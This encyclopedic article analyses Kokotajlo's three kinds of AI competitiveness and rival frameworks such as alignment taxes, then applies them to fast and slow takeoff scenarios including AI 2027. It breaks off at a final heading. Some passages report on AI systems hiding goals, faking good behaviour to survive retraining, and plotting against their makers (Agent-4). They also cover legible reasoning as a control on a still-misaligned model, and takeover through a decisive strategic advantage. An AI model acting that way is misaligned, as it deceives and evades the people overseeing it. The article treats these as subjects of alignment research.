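# Performance, cost and date: Daniel Kokotajlo's three kinds of AI competitiveness

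## The three kinds of competitiveness and the question behind them

In AI safety, the competitiveness of an AI design is its ability to hold its own against other designs that people could build. Competitiveness matters because a safe design protects nobody if everyone uses something else. On 30 March 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo split the idea into three parts in a short post, *Three kinds of competitiveness*: how well a system performs, how much it costs, and how soon somebody can make it. The post appeared on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group where Kokotajlo then worked, and was also posted to LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where much of the field debates its ideas.

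Kokotajlo had left a philosophy PhD for that job. He later worked at OpenAI and quit after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit whose scenario *AI 2027* (2025) he wrote with Scott Alexander and others. He drew the distinctions in 2020 to help work out whether aligned AI (AI that tries to do what its builders want) could survive in an economy alongside AI whose makers cut ethical corners.

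### Why safe AI has to compete

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, had already made competitiveness one of his requirements for any alignment method. He observed that people can always avoid building unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so the hard question is how much they have to give up to avoid it.

Suppose aligned systems need 50% more computing power than unaligned ones. A company that insists on alignment then gets less done for its money than a company that doesn't, and it falls behind. A country that holds back its own industry for safety's sake likewise risks falling behind a less cautious one. Unless everyone coordinates, whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will have the most efficient systems. The wider the efficiency gap, the more the signatories to any agreement have to give up.

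Christiano discussed the same issue in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He saw a tension between the AI that works best and the AI that robustly shares human values, which could be resolved if developers agree to build the beneficial kind or if researchers make enough technical progress to remove the trade-off. He said competitive pressure was "in some sense" "the only reason there's a problem", but then partly retracted this. He guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without rivals, because people would still want nicer things next year and would deploy AI as soon as it was practical. He also doubted that a careful leader could take its time, because the first developers of human-level AI will probably be working in a world already full of AI that is almost as good.

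He set a severe standard for success, which was that the share of resources spent on alignment should fall towards zero as systems grow more powerful. He granted that society would make some sacrifices for safety, but he wanted a standard this strict to guard against self-deception. It is fairly easy to tell that a method is plausibly competitive but very hard to tell how far short an uncompetitive one will fall, so a researcher who settles for "probably close enough" can be wrong by a wide margin without noticing.

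What a developer gives up to align a system is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. The term is slightly misleading because, as LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* explains, the tax includes developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If alignment removes all of a system's performance, the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. Real cases presumably fall between these extremes, and for them Christiano distinguishes getting people to pay the tax from finding ways to reduce it. For this distinction, the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* cites a talk dated 3 April 2020, four days after Kokotajlo's post.

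### A dilemma from 2019

Kokotajlo had written about competitiveness a few months earlier in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, which was online by late December 2019. Prosaic alignment is work on aligning AI built with present methods, without new ideas about the nature of intelligence. The post conjectures that cutting-edge AI will come from cutting-edge algorithms, trained towards cutting-edge objectives in cutting-edge environments, and that a project that lacks any of these will suffer a "major competitiveness penalty". This would be a problem for many safety schemes, because they dictate what the AI trains on.

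His example supposes that the best known way to reach general intelligence is to evolve giant neural networks on a large collection of video games. The safety scheme is debate, in which developers train an AI to win arguments in front of human judges and then have it debate important questions. They could train the debater from scratch, but if the conjecture is right, it will be much worse at getting to the truth than a system trained on the games. Or they could train a system on the games first and then retrain it to debate. That system would be capable, but they would have deliberately created something with the wrong goals, and it may learn to behave well merely to get through the retraining. Kokotajlo allowed that an uncompetitive scheme could still be useful if lobbying kept the more competitive, unsafe systems off the market, though he thought that would be hard too.

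The replies weakened the argument. One commenter proposed training both abilities together from the start, so that a question-answering system improves alongside the agent and knows whatever the agent knows. The commenter cautiously guessed that AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, would have been nearly as good if it had also had to answer questions, but called this an empirical question. Kokotajlo agreed that prosaic alignment depends partly on the empirical premise that joint training carries no major penalty, though he was more sceptical of that premise. He also conceded that the dilemma might not arise if the leading AI learned mainly by predicting text and never became goal-directed.

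He later added that pretrained language models had mostly borne this out, and that he should have doubted it less. This concession covers only models fresh from text prediction, and the agents that companies now build get a good deal of further training. He told a US Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) that these agents sometimes pursue goals other than the ones they were given, and sometimes hide it.

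The most relevant part of the 2019 post is a footnote in which Kokotajlo separates resource-competitiveness from date-competitiveness by imagining two worlds. In the first, the insights that allow unsafe AI also allow equally powerful safe AI, but the safe AI costs substantially more. In the second, safe AI ends up costing about the same, but there is a dangerous period when people can build powerful unsafe AI and nobody knows how to make a safe version. A cheaper method would solve the problem in the first world, but it would not help in the second until somebody found it. Kokotajlo thought his dilemma applied to both kinds of competitiveness and was more worried about date-competitiveness.

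### The definitions

The 2020 post keeps date and replaces "resource" with two separate ideas. All three definitions are comparative, and all come in degrees.

A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it can do the relevant tasks as well as or better than competing systems. One that beats every rival is very performance-competitive, and one that is almost as good as the best is less so. For AI, Kokotajlo counts all three forms of superior intelligence distinguished by the philosopher Nick Bostrom as part of performance: thinking faster, thinking better, and combining many minds into a more capable whole.

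A system is cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build, to operate, or both, than its competitors. If it is much more expensive, it is not cost-competitive at all. A commenter on the post pointed out that high running costs hurt a design's chances more than high building costs do. Some safety proposals, such as those that need human feedback long after deployment, would be expensive to run.

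A system is date-competitive to the extent that its makers can create it sooner than its competitors, or not much later. If they can create it only after a prohibitive delay, it is not date-competitive. The same commenter suggested that how soon a proposal could be built depends on how many conceptual insights it still needs and how hard the details are to get right.

Kokotajlo then defines three matching kinds of competition. A performance competition is one that performance-competitiveness helps you win, and the more it helps, the more intense the performance competition is. He defines cost and date competitions the same way. Most real contests are all three to some degree, while a contest decided by drawing lots is none of them.

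So competitiveness is a property of a design, whereas intensity is a property of the contest it enters. If a safe design costs three times as much as its rivals, whether it loses depends on how intense the cost competition is, and a rich government in a hurry may hardly care. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because which tasks count as "relevant tasks" depends on the contest. An adviser to a head of state and a warehouse robot need to do different things, so the same design can score well on performance in one contest and badly in another. Still, the distinction helps readers avoid assuming that a safety method must lose because it is expensive.

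Kokotajlo did what he called a brief search of the AI Alignment Forum for the word "competitive" and found that writers usually meant performance, sometimes cost, and sometimes both. This is thin evidence, but it fits Christiano's framing, which was largely about efficiency. The idea of date competitiveness was already in use, but it had no name. Kokotajlo suspected that the argument of one important post was essentially to do prosaic alignment in case only prosaic AI is date-competitive. On that reading, a deeper theory of intelligence might well lead to safer AI, but it might arrive after somebody had already built dangerous AI without it.

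### Hard cases

Speed is hard to place in this scheme. In the LessWrong discussion of AI Impacts' *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, one commenter observed that speed is an aspect of performance, and the reply was that an upgrade which makes an AI run faster, with no side effects, improves both performance and cost. That seems right, because the system finishes sooner and the same hardware does more work in a day, so each task costs less. But if the developer gets the extra speed by adding chips, performance goes up and cost-competitiveness may go down. Performance and cost are therefore not independent, and one of the points on which rival schemes differ is whether to separate them at all.

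Kokotajlo found date-competitiveness harder to define. In his own comment on *Three kinds of competitiveness*, he wondered whether the definition should depend on when a system "is built" instead of when it "can be built". The difference matters in a FOOM, the nickname for a very fast takeoff inside a single AI system or laboratory. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose a FOOM gives the first laboratory to reach it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to control the future. (In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo equates this with being able to take over the world.) If date-competitive means "is built" sooner, a FOOM is an extremely intense date competition, because the design actually built first wins.

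If "more date-competitive" means "can be built sooner", the answer depends on who is in the lead. Kokotajlo imagines a handful of major projects, all fairly responsible. If a risky design becomes feasible in January and a safer one in June, the risky design is more date-competitive and has better odds of being built, but the projects could choose to wait for the safer one.

He did not settle the question, and the post kept the word "can". That seems the better choice. If the definition said "is built", a laboratory's decision to wait would change how date-competitive a design was, even though the design was no easier or harder to make. It would also be impossible to say that the leading projects passed over the more date-competitive design, which one might hope to say some day. The drawback of keeping "can" is that nobody can call a fast takeoff an intense date competition without first looking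 at the people running the projects.

In his September 2026 testimony, Kokotajlo described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing each other towards superintelligence. He said the heads of the big companies had agreed on the need to slow down but had not meaningfully done so, and he wanted the US government to step in. Katja Grace, who had commented on a draft of the 2020 post, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good for the racers, even on selfish grounds. These claims can both be true, because a contest counts as a date competition only if being early helps to win it, and companies can race as fast as possible even when it doesn't.

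Another objection is that date is just a deadline, not a kind of competitiveness, so we could simply ask for a safety scheme that is competitive on cost and performance and that people can build fairly quickly. Kokotajlo raised this objection himself and gave three answers. The first, that "date-competitive" is less clumsy, won't persuade anyone who dislikes jargon. The second is that the term helps distinguish date competitions from contests in which timing matters less. The third and best is that date really is comparative. Unlike a deadline, date-competitiveness depends on how long the safe scheme takes relative to the unaligned ones, and sooner is better, though later is not necessarily fatal. If the research behind the unaligned systems slips by a year, a safe design that was a year behind becomes date-competitive without any improvement.

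His example was uploads, which are emulations of particular human brains running on computers. One old proposal for a safe transition is to upload people we trust before anyone builds another sort of advanced AI. The classic criticism is that neuromorphic AI, which borrows from how brains work without copying a particular one, will probably come first. A team that understands brains well enough to emulate one may well have been able to build something brain-like somewhat earlier. This criticism can be correct even if uploads would be capable, cheap and trustworthy. It is less clear how confident anyone should be about the order. According to another comment in the thread, neuromorphic AI is probably ahead of uploads on performance, cost and date, though the comment adds in brackets that it might be behind on date. Large language models ended up arriving before either.

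## Other ways to divide competitiveness: one overhead figure, two stages or three taxes

There are three ways to merge two of the three kinds of competitiveness, and each had a supporter in the comments on the AI Impacts post. Paul Christiano merges performance with cost. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, merges cost with date. Another commenter expected to merge performance with date. Kokotajlo said it made him "very happy" that every combination had a supporter, and thought people could talk about competitiveness in general and name the kind only when they needed to. Merging two kinds does no harm as long as one can stand in for the other, which depends on the contest.

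### One overhead figure

Christiano argues that people can usually trade performance against cost continuously. The owner of a weaker system can often match a stronger one by spending more, for instance by running it for longer. So he combines performance and cost into a single measure, "competitive with X% overhead", where the overhead is the extra cost of getting the same performance from the safer system. A safe design with 10% overhead matches its rival's performance at 1.1 times the cost.

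Nuclear weapons look like an exception, since no ordinary bomb does what a nuclear bomb does. Christiano answered that you can still ask how much more a similarly destructive campaign would cost with conventional explosives. This turns a difference in performance into a difference in cost, but it leaves out time. A conventional campaign may take months, during which the other side can shoot back, and a government that needs the result tonight can't get it by spending more.

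Christiano also saw that the measure becomes unreliable when the gap is large. Nobody knows what a technology would look like if its owners spent a thousand times more on it, because they would have to change so much along the way. He therefore suggested counting in steps of 10%. In a sequence of technologies A0, A1, A2 and so on up to AN, each 10% cheaper than the one before, AN is N steps better than A0. This method only requires comparing neighbours, where spending a tenth more is realistic. Seventy increases of 10% multiply up to 1.1^70, or about 790. (If each technology costs 10% less than the last, the factor is nearer 1,600.) But the method needs a chain of technologies in between, and a safe AI design and its unsafe rival may not have one.

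Another comment in the thread applied the overhead figure to iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a proposal to repeatedly train a model to imitate a human helped by copies of that model. Kokotajlo had rated IDA as not very cost-competitive, but the commenter replied that the goal is an overhead of about 10%, and that the outcome depends on the reward function, which scores the model's behaviour during training. If scoring an attempt costs as much as making it, scoring every attempt doubles the total cost, but scoring one in ten adds only 10%. That might be enough if most of what the model has to learn is how to get things done in its environment. The commenter called this a big open question, and a later reply conceded that the best implementation at the time would be neither competitive nor reliably aligned as it grew.

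### What performance is worth

Kokotajlo accepted that performance and cost are interchangeable in most cases, but he thought the chance that AI would be an exception was large enough to justify keeping them separate. He also gave a better argument, that the exchange rate between them varies. In an economy that AI agents gradually take over, he suggested, doubling an agent's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its cost to a quarter. In a conflict that rival factions fight mainly through clever strategy, it might be worth as much as cutting the cost to one hundredth.

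Suppose a safe design costs the same as its rival but is half as capable. In the gradual economy it competes as if it were 4 times as expensive, an overhead of 300%. In the strategic conflict it competes as if it were 100 times as expensive, an overhead of 9,900%. Measured in Christiano's steps of 10%, the design is about 15 steps behind in the gradual economy and 48 in the strategic conflict.

Smaller gaps follow the same pattern if we assume that every doubling of capability is worth the same factor:

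| | Gradual economy | Strategic conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling capability is worth | a quarter of the price | 1% of the price |
| Handicap of a design half as capable | 4 times | 100 times |
| Handicap of a design 10% less capable | 1.23 times | 2 times |
| Extra capability that makes up for a 50% higher price | 22% | 6% |

The bottom row matters most for safety methods that cost money but don't weaken the system. In the conflict, a slight edge in capability makes up for a large difference in price.

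Kokotajlo made these exchange rates up for the sake of argument, and nobody has a scale on which one system is exactly twice as intelligent as another. Christiano's figure has the advantage that money is easy to measure. But Kokotajlo's argument only requires that the rate differ between contests. If it does, a design's "X% overhead" in one contest can't be carried over to another. For two systems competing to do a known job, such as answering customers' emails, one overhead figure is probably enough. If we don't know what the contest will be, it is safer to state both quantities, as Kokotajlo proposed, by saying that a design uses Y% more computing power but is Z% more capable.

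### Two stages: making the system and using it

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness by stage. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a training method without losing its entire lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system, if the method succeeds, would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

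A method that takes six extra months would erase a two-month lead but not a one-year lead, so Hubinger's test depends on the team's position as well as the design. It also combines money and time, since a team can lose its lead by running short of either. The performance test, though, is less comparative than Kokotajlo's, because a system could do every job people have in mind and still lose its customers to a slightly better one.

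Hubinger applies both tests to imitative amplification, a simple form of IDA. A person answers questions with the model's help, and developers train the model to imitate the answers. The person then gives better answers with the improved model's help, and the training continues. With unlimited training, the model would imitate an enormous tree of people who consult one another. In one version, a person with access to an earlier copy of the model also periodically inspects the current one for signs of deception.

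Hubinger sees two ways the method could fail to be training-competitive. First, imitation might give the model too little information per example to learn quickly. He expects imitation of human language to be good enough for mostly intellectual work, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control, so competitiveness depends on what the economy wants AI for. Second, the models might be too opaque to ever pass inspection. About a month later, in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, he added that the human data might be hard to collect. He said "we really don't know" how training-competitive the method will be, but he took some hope from the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learn in a similar way.

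Performance depends on what the tree of people could do. The method should be competitive if people can always break a hard problem into easier ones, but it won't be if some problems need a flash of insight that no number of consultants can put together. Only the people who supply the training data need to be able to break problems down this way, and developers could train them to do it.

Hubinger had tried an earlier version of this division in a comment under Kokotajlo's post. He called the second half "objective competitiveness", meaning the usefulness of a system that succeeds at its training objective. He worried that readers would take "objective" as the opposite of "subjective" and said he might switch to "performance". Kokotajlo warned him that objective and performance competitiveness differ because of inner alignment, which is whether a trained model pursues the objective it was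 trained on. For example, a training objective might be one that would produce a brilliant scientific adviser, but the model might learn to pursue something else that only coincided with good answers during training. The system would then be a poor adviser, and so performance-uncompetitive, even though its sound training objective makes it objective-competitive.

Hubinger's paper uses the new name with the old meaning. It judges imitative amplification by the tree of people that the model would imitate in the limit, and treats the risk that training produces a different model as part of inner alignment, a separate item on its checklist. That is consistent, but anyone who reuses the paper's "performance competitive" judgments in Kokotajlo's scheme will overrate designs that perform well only if training produces the intended model.

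Hubinger mildly preferred his own division because it shows a researcher whether to strengthen the objective or improve the training process. He granted that Kokotajlo's covers more than present-day machine learning. Kokotajlo thought that cost and date deserved separate names because they vary independently, and schemes that do better on one might even tend to do worse on the other. Some safety schemes are already well specified but would need huge amounts of computing power. Others need less computing power but are still vague, so they would take a lot of adjustment and cautious testing. A rich government could pay for more computing power much more easily than it could avoid years of testing, so it seems right to keep cost and date separate.

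### The cost of running the system

Running costs don't fit clearly into Hubinger's scheme. They come after training, and a system can be excellent at its job and still too expensive to use. Kokotajlo noticed in 2020 that, because of running costs, training competitiveness would not correspond exactly to his own cost and date. He doubted this would matter much, because he expected running costs to be far less relevant to controlling the future than the costs of training, data-gathering and infrastructure.

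AI companies' accounts now allow a rough check. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, and its cost of revenue, which TechSpot attributes to inference (running trained models for users), was $7.5 billion. That is about 39 cents spent on running models for every dollar spent on development, up from 34 cents the year before, based on the audited figures in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Research budgets also cover things other than computing, so OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, a major supplier of its computing power, may be a fairer comparison. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*, those payments were $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion in cost of revenue, or 57 cents on the dollar.

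Other estimates put the cost of running OpenAI's models higher. Sacra, a private-company research firm, estimates that OpenAI's inference cost $8.4 billion in 2025 and projects $14.1 billion for 2026. The 2025 figure exceeds the entire cost of revenue in the accounts, so the two figures must cover different costs. Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, estimated that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference between August and December 2025, against revenue of $6 billion. Anthropic devotes a larger share of its spending to development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's computing bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. The company estimates that less than a third of that went to serving customers.

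So far, Kokotajlo has been right that creation would cost more than operation, but "much less relevant" looks too strong. The comparison also overstates the cost of creation, in his favor, because a year's research budget covers failed experiments and future models as well as the system now on sale. Company accounts can't settle his claim, which was about control of the future. Still, a safety method that added 10% to running costs would have cost OpenAI about $750 million in 2025, and more as use grew.

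Some designs might avoid this by doing the expensive work in training. Hubinger told the Future of Life Institute that developers who train an AI by debate might eventually be able to use the first debater's answer and skip the debate.

### Performance that arrives later

The commenter who would merge performance with date argued that the performance of most safety methods will depend on how much research goes into them. A half-developed method gives a weak system now and perhaps a strong one later. If safe AI will take another year to match today's best systems, its shortfall can be described either as worse performance now or as a year's delay.

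This works only if more research would close the gap. Kokotajlo suspected that IDA has a ceiling, because a system that only matches what a person could do with plenty of time is still well short of superintelligence. He was content to use the IDA system to help solve alignment and build something better. The commenter agreed about the ceiling but thought it might not matter, since a world with trillions of safe systems at that level would probably be out of danger. On this view, IDA could perform worse than superintelligence and still be good enough, provided that it arrives first and people don't wreck things in the meantime.

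The two also discussed inner alignment as a source of delay for IDA. Kokotajlo pointed out that it would delay almost every other alignment scheme too, and the commenter largely agreed, with emulated brains as a possible exception. A delay shared by all safety schemes doesn't help anyone choose between them, though it does put them all behind unaligned AI, whose builders don't have to wait for a solution.

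### Three alignment taxes

Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, independently came up with the division closest to Kokotajlo's. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* classifies the disadvantages of aligning a model. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to turn a pretrained model, which has had only its initial training on large amounts of data, into a sufficiently aligned one. Kokotajlo, who had given feedback on Leike's draft, later added a note to his own post saying, without explanation, that he liked Leike's version "somewhat more".

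The taxes match performance, cost and date fairly well, but running costs end up in an unexpected place:

| | Christiano's overhead | Hubinger's two stages | Leike's three taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | in the overhead | performance competitiveness, if the method succeeds | performance tax |
| Cost to build | in the overhead | training competitiveness | development tax |
| Cost to run | in the overhead | no clear place | performance tax, when measured in computing power |
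| Date | left out | training competitiveness | time-to-deployment tax, from the pretrained model onwards |

Leike compares a model with its own unaligned version, whereas Kokotajlo compares it with whatever the competition has. A company with a poor pretrained model could lose even with no alignment tax, and one far enough ahead could win despite a heavy tax. Leike's argument about markets assumes that every company has a roughly equal pretrained model. The taxes are also hard to apply to something like an emulated brain, which has no unaligned version to compare it with.

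The other gap concerns date. Leike measures time from when the pretrained model exists, so his figure covers how long a known procedure takes. OpenAI cut that time from about nine months for GPT-3 to three months, but Leike warned that a faster procedure won't help once it no longer works for newer models, for example when they do tasks that humans struggle to evaluate. He suggested that the whole research effort behind a lasting solution might count as part of the development tax. That would treat the research as an expense, whereas Kokotajlo's date-competitiveness treats it as a delay, which matters more if someone can build dangerous AI in the meantime.

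A tax can also be negative. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to untuned models of similar size. This gives some support to a fourth kind of competitiveness that Kokotajlo considered, "alignment-competitiveness", meaning being at least as aligned as competing systems. He thought the term sounded silly but would let people say they hope for intense alignment competition. One commenter was ambivalent because the usual question is whether aligned systems can compete with unaligned ones.

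### Measuring the tax in computing power

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures the performance tax as the extra computing power the aligned model needs at runtime to match the unaligned model's performance on a given capability. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. For example, if the aligned model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing power, so the tax is 100%.

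Leike's other example, a model that needs four answers on 10% of tasks, contains a mistake. He multiplies 4 by 10% and gets a tax of 40%, but the model would have produced one answer to each of those tasks anyway, so only three of the four are extra. The total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original computing power, and the tax is 30%. In general, if a share p of tasks needs k times the computing power, the tax is p × (k − 1). For the model that always needs two answers, p is 1 and k is 2, so this formula gives the correct tax of 100%, while Leike's multiplication would give 200%.

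The formula assumes that all tasks initially used about the same amount of computing power and that somebody can tell which ones need extra attempts. If nobody can, the model has to produce four answers every time, and the tax rises to 300%. The measure also fails when extra attempts don't help. A model that refuses a legitimate request will often refuse it again, and then no finite percentage measures the customer's loss.

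### Where a large tax is bearable

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. He was much less worried about a tax on AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to compete for customers and they produce knowledge that developers ought to share.

His example supposes that each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work, which would cost 1% of the new system's development budget if an untaxed AI did it. With a 1,000% tax, the AI researcher needs eleven times the computing power, so the work costs 11% of the budget. The whole project then costs about a tenth more, which a developer could probably accept. This result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the untaxed work cost 10% of the budget, the same tax would raise that to 110%. Leike adds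 that the tax on the next generation must not be much higher than on the current one, or the taxes will compound across generations.

He also considers a world where researchers have to find a lasting solution only once. The percentage hardly matters in that world, as long as humanity can raise enough money to cover the full cost before it is too late. Depending on the numbers, he thinks a tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable.

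Delay is the tax that automated alignment research can't easily tolerate. Leike says that if alignment falls behind AI's growing abilities, people would have to slow down or pause AI, which would be very hard to coordinate. In Kokotajlo's terms, the research faces little competition on cost or performance but serious competition on date. A large performance tax is therefore mostly a matter of money if the AI researcher can use its extra computing power to run a thousand copies side by side, but it could make the research arrive too late if each step has to wait for the last.

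## Which kind matters in fast and slow takeoffs

Whether a safer design can succeed despite being late, expensive or weak depends on how AI develops after it reaches roughly human ability. In a 2020 post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo sketched three futures in which different kinds of competitiveness matter, then considered how three safety proposals would do in them. He warned that these were illustrations, not the futures he considered most likely, and that his remarks on the proposals were "mere hot takes".

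### Three futures

In the scenario Kokotajlo calls FOOM, an AI system passes a level of performance beyond which it improves very fast and gets much cheaper, all within one laboratory. Whoever benefits from these gains has a decisive strategic advantage, so control over the future is mostly a date competition, at least if what counts is which design somebody builds first. A project whose system is twice as capable as its rival's and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, will lose because the contest is over before its system exists. At the exchange rates he suggested for his slower scenarios, the same system would compete as if it cost an eighth as much as its rival, or even a two-hundredth.

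In Gradual Economic Takeover, the world economy speeds up over several decades and fills with billions of AI agents that can do most kinds of work. No person, group or AI holds most of the power. The most popular AI designs make up the bulk of the economy, so their values shape the future, and the most popular designs are those with the best combination of performance and cost. Kokotajlo thought date would be mostly irrelevant. That may be slightly overstated, since an early design can win customers and money that help it stay ahead, but a delay of 100 days would hardly matter over several decades.

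Final Conflict takes place in the same economy, except that several powerful factions spend almost a decade scheming against each other, mainly through propaganda, alliances and other methods short of open war. Good strategy beats wealth, so a faction needs the most capable AI advisers it can get and cares much less about their price. The competition for control over the future is therefore mostly about performance. AI systems also compete for popularity in the wider economy, where Kokotajlo thought all three kinds of competition would be moderately intense.

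### Three proposals

Value learning means training state-of-the-art AI to have human values. Kokotajlo rated it very performance-competitive and pretty cost-competitive, because it would be added to the best existing systems. He thought it wasn't very date-competitive, since it seemed harder to get right than other proposals.

Kokotajlo gave nearly the opposite ratings to IDA, which trains a model to imitate a human helped by copies of the model. He considered it decently date-competitive but weaker on cost and performance.

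Impact regularisation modifies a state-of-the-art design, for example by penalising side effects during training, so that the AI avoids having a big effect on the world. Kokotajlo rated it cost-competitive and fairly date-competitive, while its performance would depend on the job. An AI can process invoices without changing much else, but it can't usefully advise a world leader without having an impact.

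The post applies these ratings to only some of the scenarios. The table uses plain text for verdicts the post states and italics for verdicts that only follow from its ratings.

| | FOOM | Gradual Economic Takeover | Final Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning | *Probably too late* | Good, because there is time to get it right | *Good, if it is ready early in the decade* |
| IDA | Viable, because it is strong enough to start the takeoff | *Weak on both cost and performance* | *Weak on performance, which matters most* |
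| Impact regularisation | *Unclear: fairly quick to build, but perhaps too timid to win* | Competitive on performance, and cheap | Very uncompetitive on performance |

No proposal does well in every column, so if the ratings are roughly right, researchers who don't know which future they will get have a reason to work on more than one.

### When a weaker design is good enough

Kokotajlo thought IDA would be viable in a FOOM despite its weak performance because it was above the threshold for starting one. Performance matters a great deal up to that threshold and very little above it. Suppose the takeoff begins at an ability score of 60. A safe design that scores 55 can't start it, but one that scores 65 in January beats a risky design that would have scored 90 in April, because by April the safe design has improved far beyond 90.

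He considered IDA's extra cost a minor problem too. The first project able to build such an AI could probably attract enormous investment before using the AI for anything, perhaps because a government nationalises it, and could then spend the money on alignment. But raising money takes time, and a nationalisation that takes six months could come too late if the contest is decided in 100 days.

Even if the threshold argument is right, an unsafe design could still cross the threshold first. Alignment takes work that careless developers can skip, so a careful project probably needs to start with a lead. Its system must then stay aligned as it improves, or the project will have won the race with a misaligned AI.

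Christiano, who devised IDA, disputed its cost rating because he was aiming for an overhead of about 10%. Kokotajlo welcomed this and replied that IDA seemed to have the best combination of all three kinds. Christiano conceded that existing versions had not reached his goal. If researchers did reach it, IDA would look much better in the gradual economy.

Performance was harder to defend, because IDA aims only to match a person with plenty of time. A commenter on the AI Impacts post had expected IDA to perform well, but later conceded that even a narrow program for predicting stock prices might beat such a person by using patterns that are very hard to find. This limitation matters less if IDA is only used to develop something better, since it then only has to be good at alignment research.

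But the stepping stone has to be ready in time. Unsafe developers get a head start while others work on inner alignment, and this head start is most dangerous in a FOOM.

### How *AI 2027* spends a two-month lead

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It was meant as a forecast, unlike the sketches from 2020. In it, the leading American company, OpenBrain, is racing a Chinese company, DeepCent (both fictional). By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, does AI research so well that the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Then the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against its makers. The team wants to shelve it and have an older model design a replacement that is transparent and trustworthy, even if less capable. OpenBrain's leaders have to decide whether to risk their two-month lead over DeepCent.

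In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps going, and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every mental task) arrives in December 2027. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' slowdown ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 off. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without somebody noticing. The change lowers performance, since Agent-4 sped up AI research by a factor of 70 and Safer-1 speeds it up by a factor of only 20.

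At those speeds, a month with Agent-4 yields as much algorithmic progress as 70 months of research without AI, and a month with Safer-1 yields as much as 20. If we ignore diminishing returns, each month of using Safer-1 instead of Agent-4 therefore gives up 50 months of ordinary progress, or a little over four years.

The 2020 version of FOOM had a threshold, but in *AI 2027* the speed-up in AI research climbs from 1.5 times in early 2026 to 3 times in January 2027, 10 times in June and 50 times in September. A weaker AI also speeds up research, but by less, so a project that accepts lower performance gets its next system later. When AI does the AI research, a system's performance-competitiveness therefore affects the date-competitiveness of its successor, and a design that is merely good enough may not stay in front.

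OpenBrain loses its lead by December but regains it with more computing power. The US president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research by a factor of 200, and DeepCent's by a factor of 150. In the terms of the 2020 post, OpenBrain gives up performance for safety, loses time as a result, and then makes up that time by buying computing power. This resembles Kokotajlo's earlier suggestion that a nationalised project could afford IDA, though here the government takes the resources from rivals.

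DeepCent has no lead, so it wants an alignment method that "doesn't significantly reduce performance and can be implemented quickly". It picks one that sounds convincing and ends up with a misaligned superhuman AI. The company insists on a low alignment tax before it knows whether any method with a tax that low will work.

IDA also appears in the scenario, but as a way to make AI more capable. Kokotajlo and colleagues have OpenBrain give a model more time to think, or run many copies and keep the best answers, and then train a new model to reach the same results faster and with less computing power. Repeating this helps produce a superhuman coder in March 2027. This version of IDA becomes competitive by dropping the human whom the model was supposed to imitate, which removes much of the reason for expecting the result to be safe, and that reason is what attracted safety researchers to the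 method.

The slowdown ending may not be very encouraging. Its writers say that it makes optimistic technical assumptions and that they don't recommend it. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticizes its "wildly optimistic miracles" and calls the race ending the only realistic one. Kokotajlo himself called the slowdown ending a "terrifying path", according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (Rodriguez, 2025). Even when OpenBrain succeeds, a small committee controls superintelligence, and the scenario doesn't specify whether the committee ever gives up that power.

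Its timing looks especially doubtful. OpenBrain slows down in October and has an aligned model by January, about three months later. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026), Kokotajlo said that solving alignment with help from expert-level AI would probably take more than a year.

A smaller lead would make things worse. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from a similar world in which two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain would use up that lead by spending a month training Safer-1.

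### Are "fast" and "slow" useful words?

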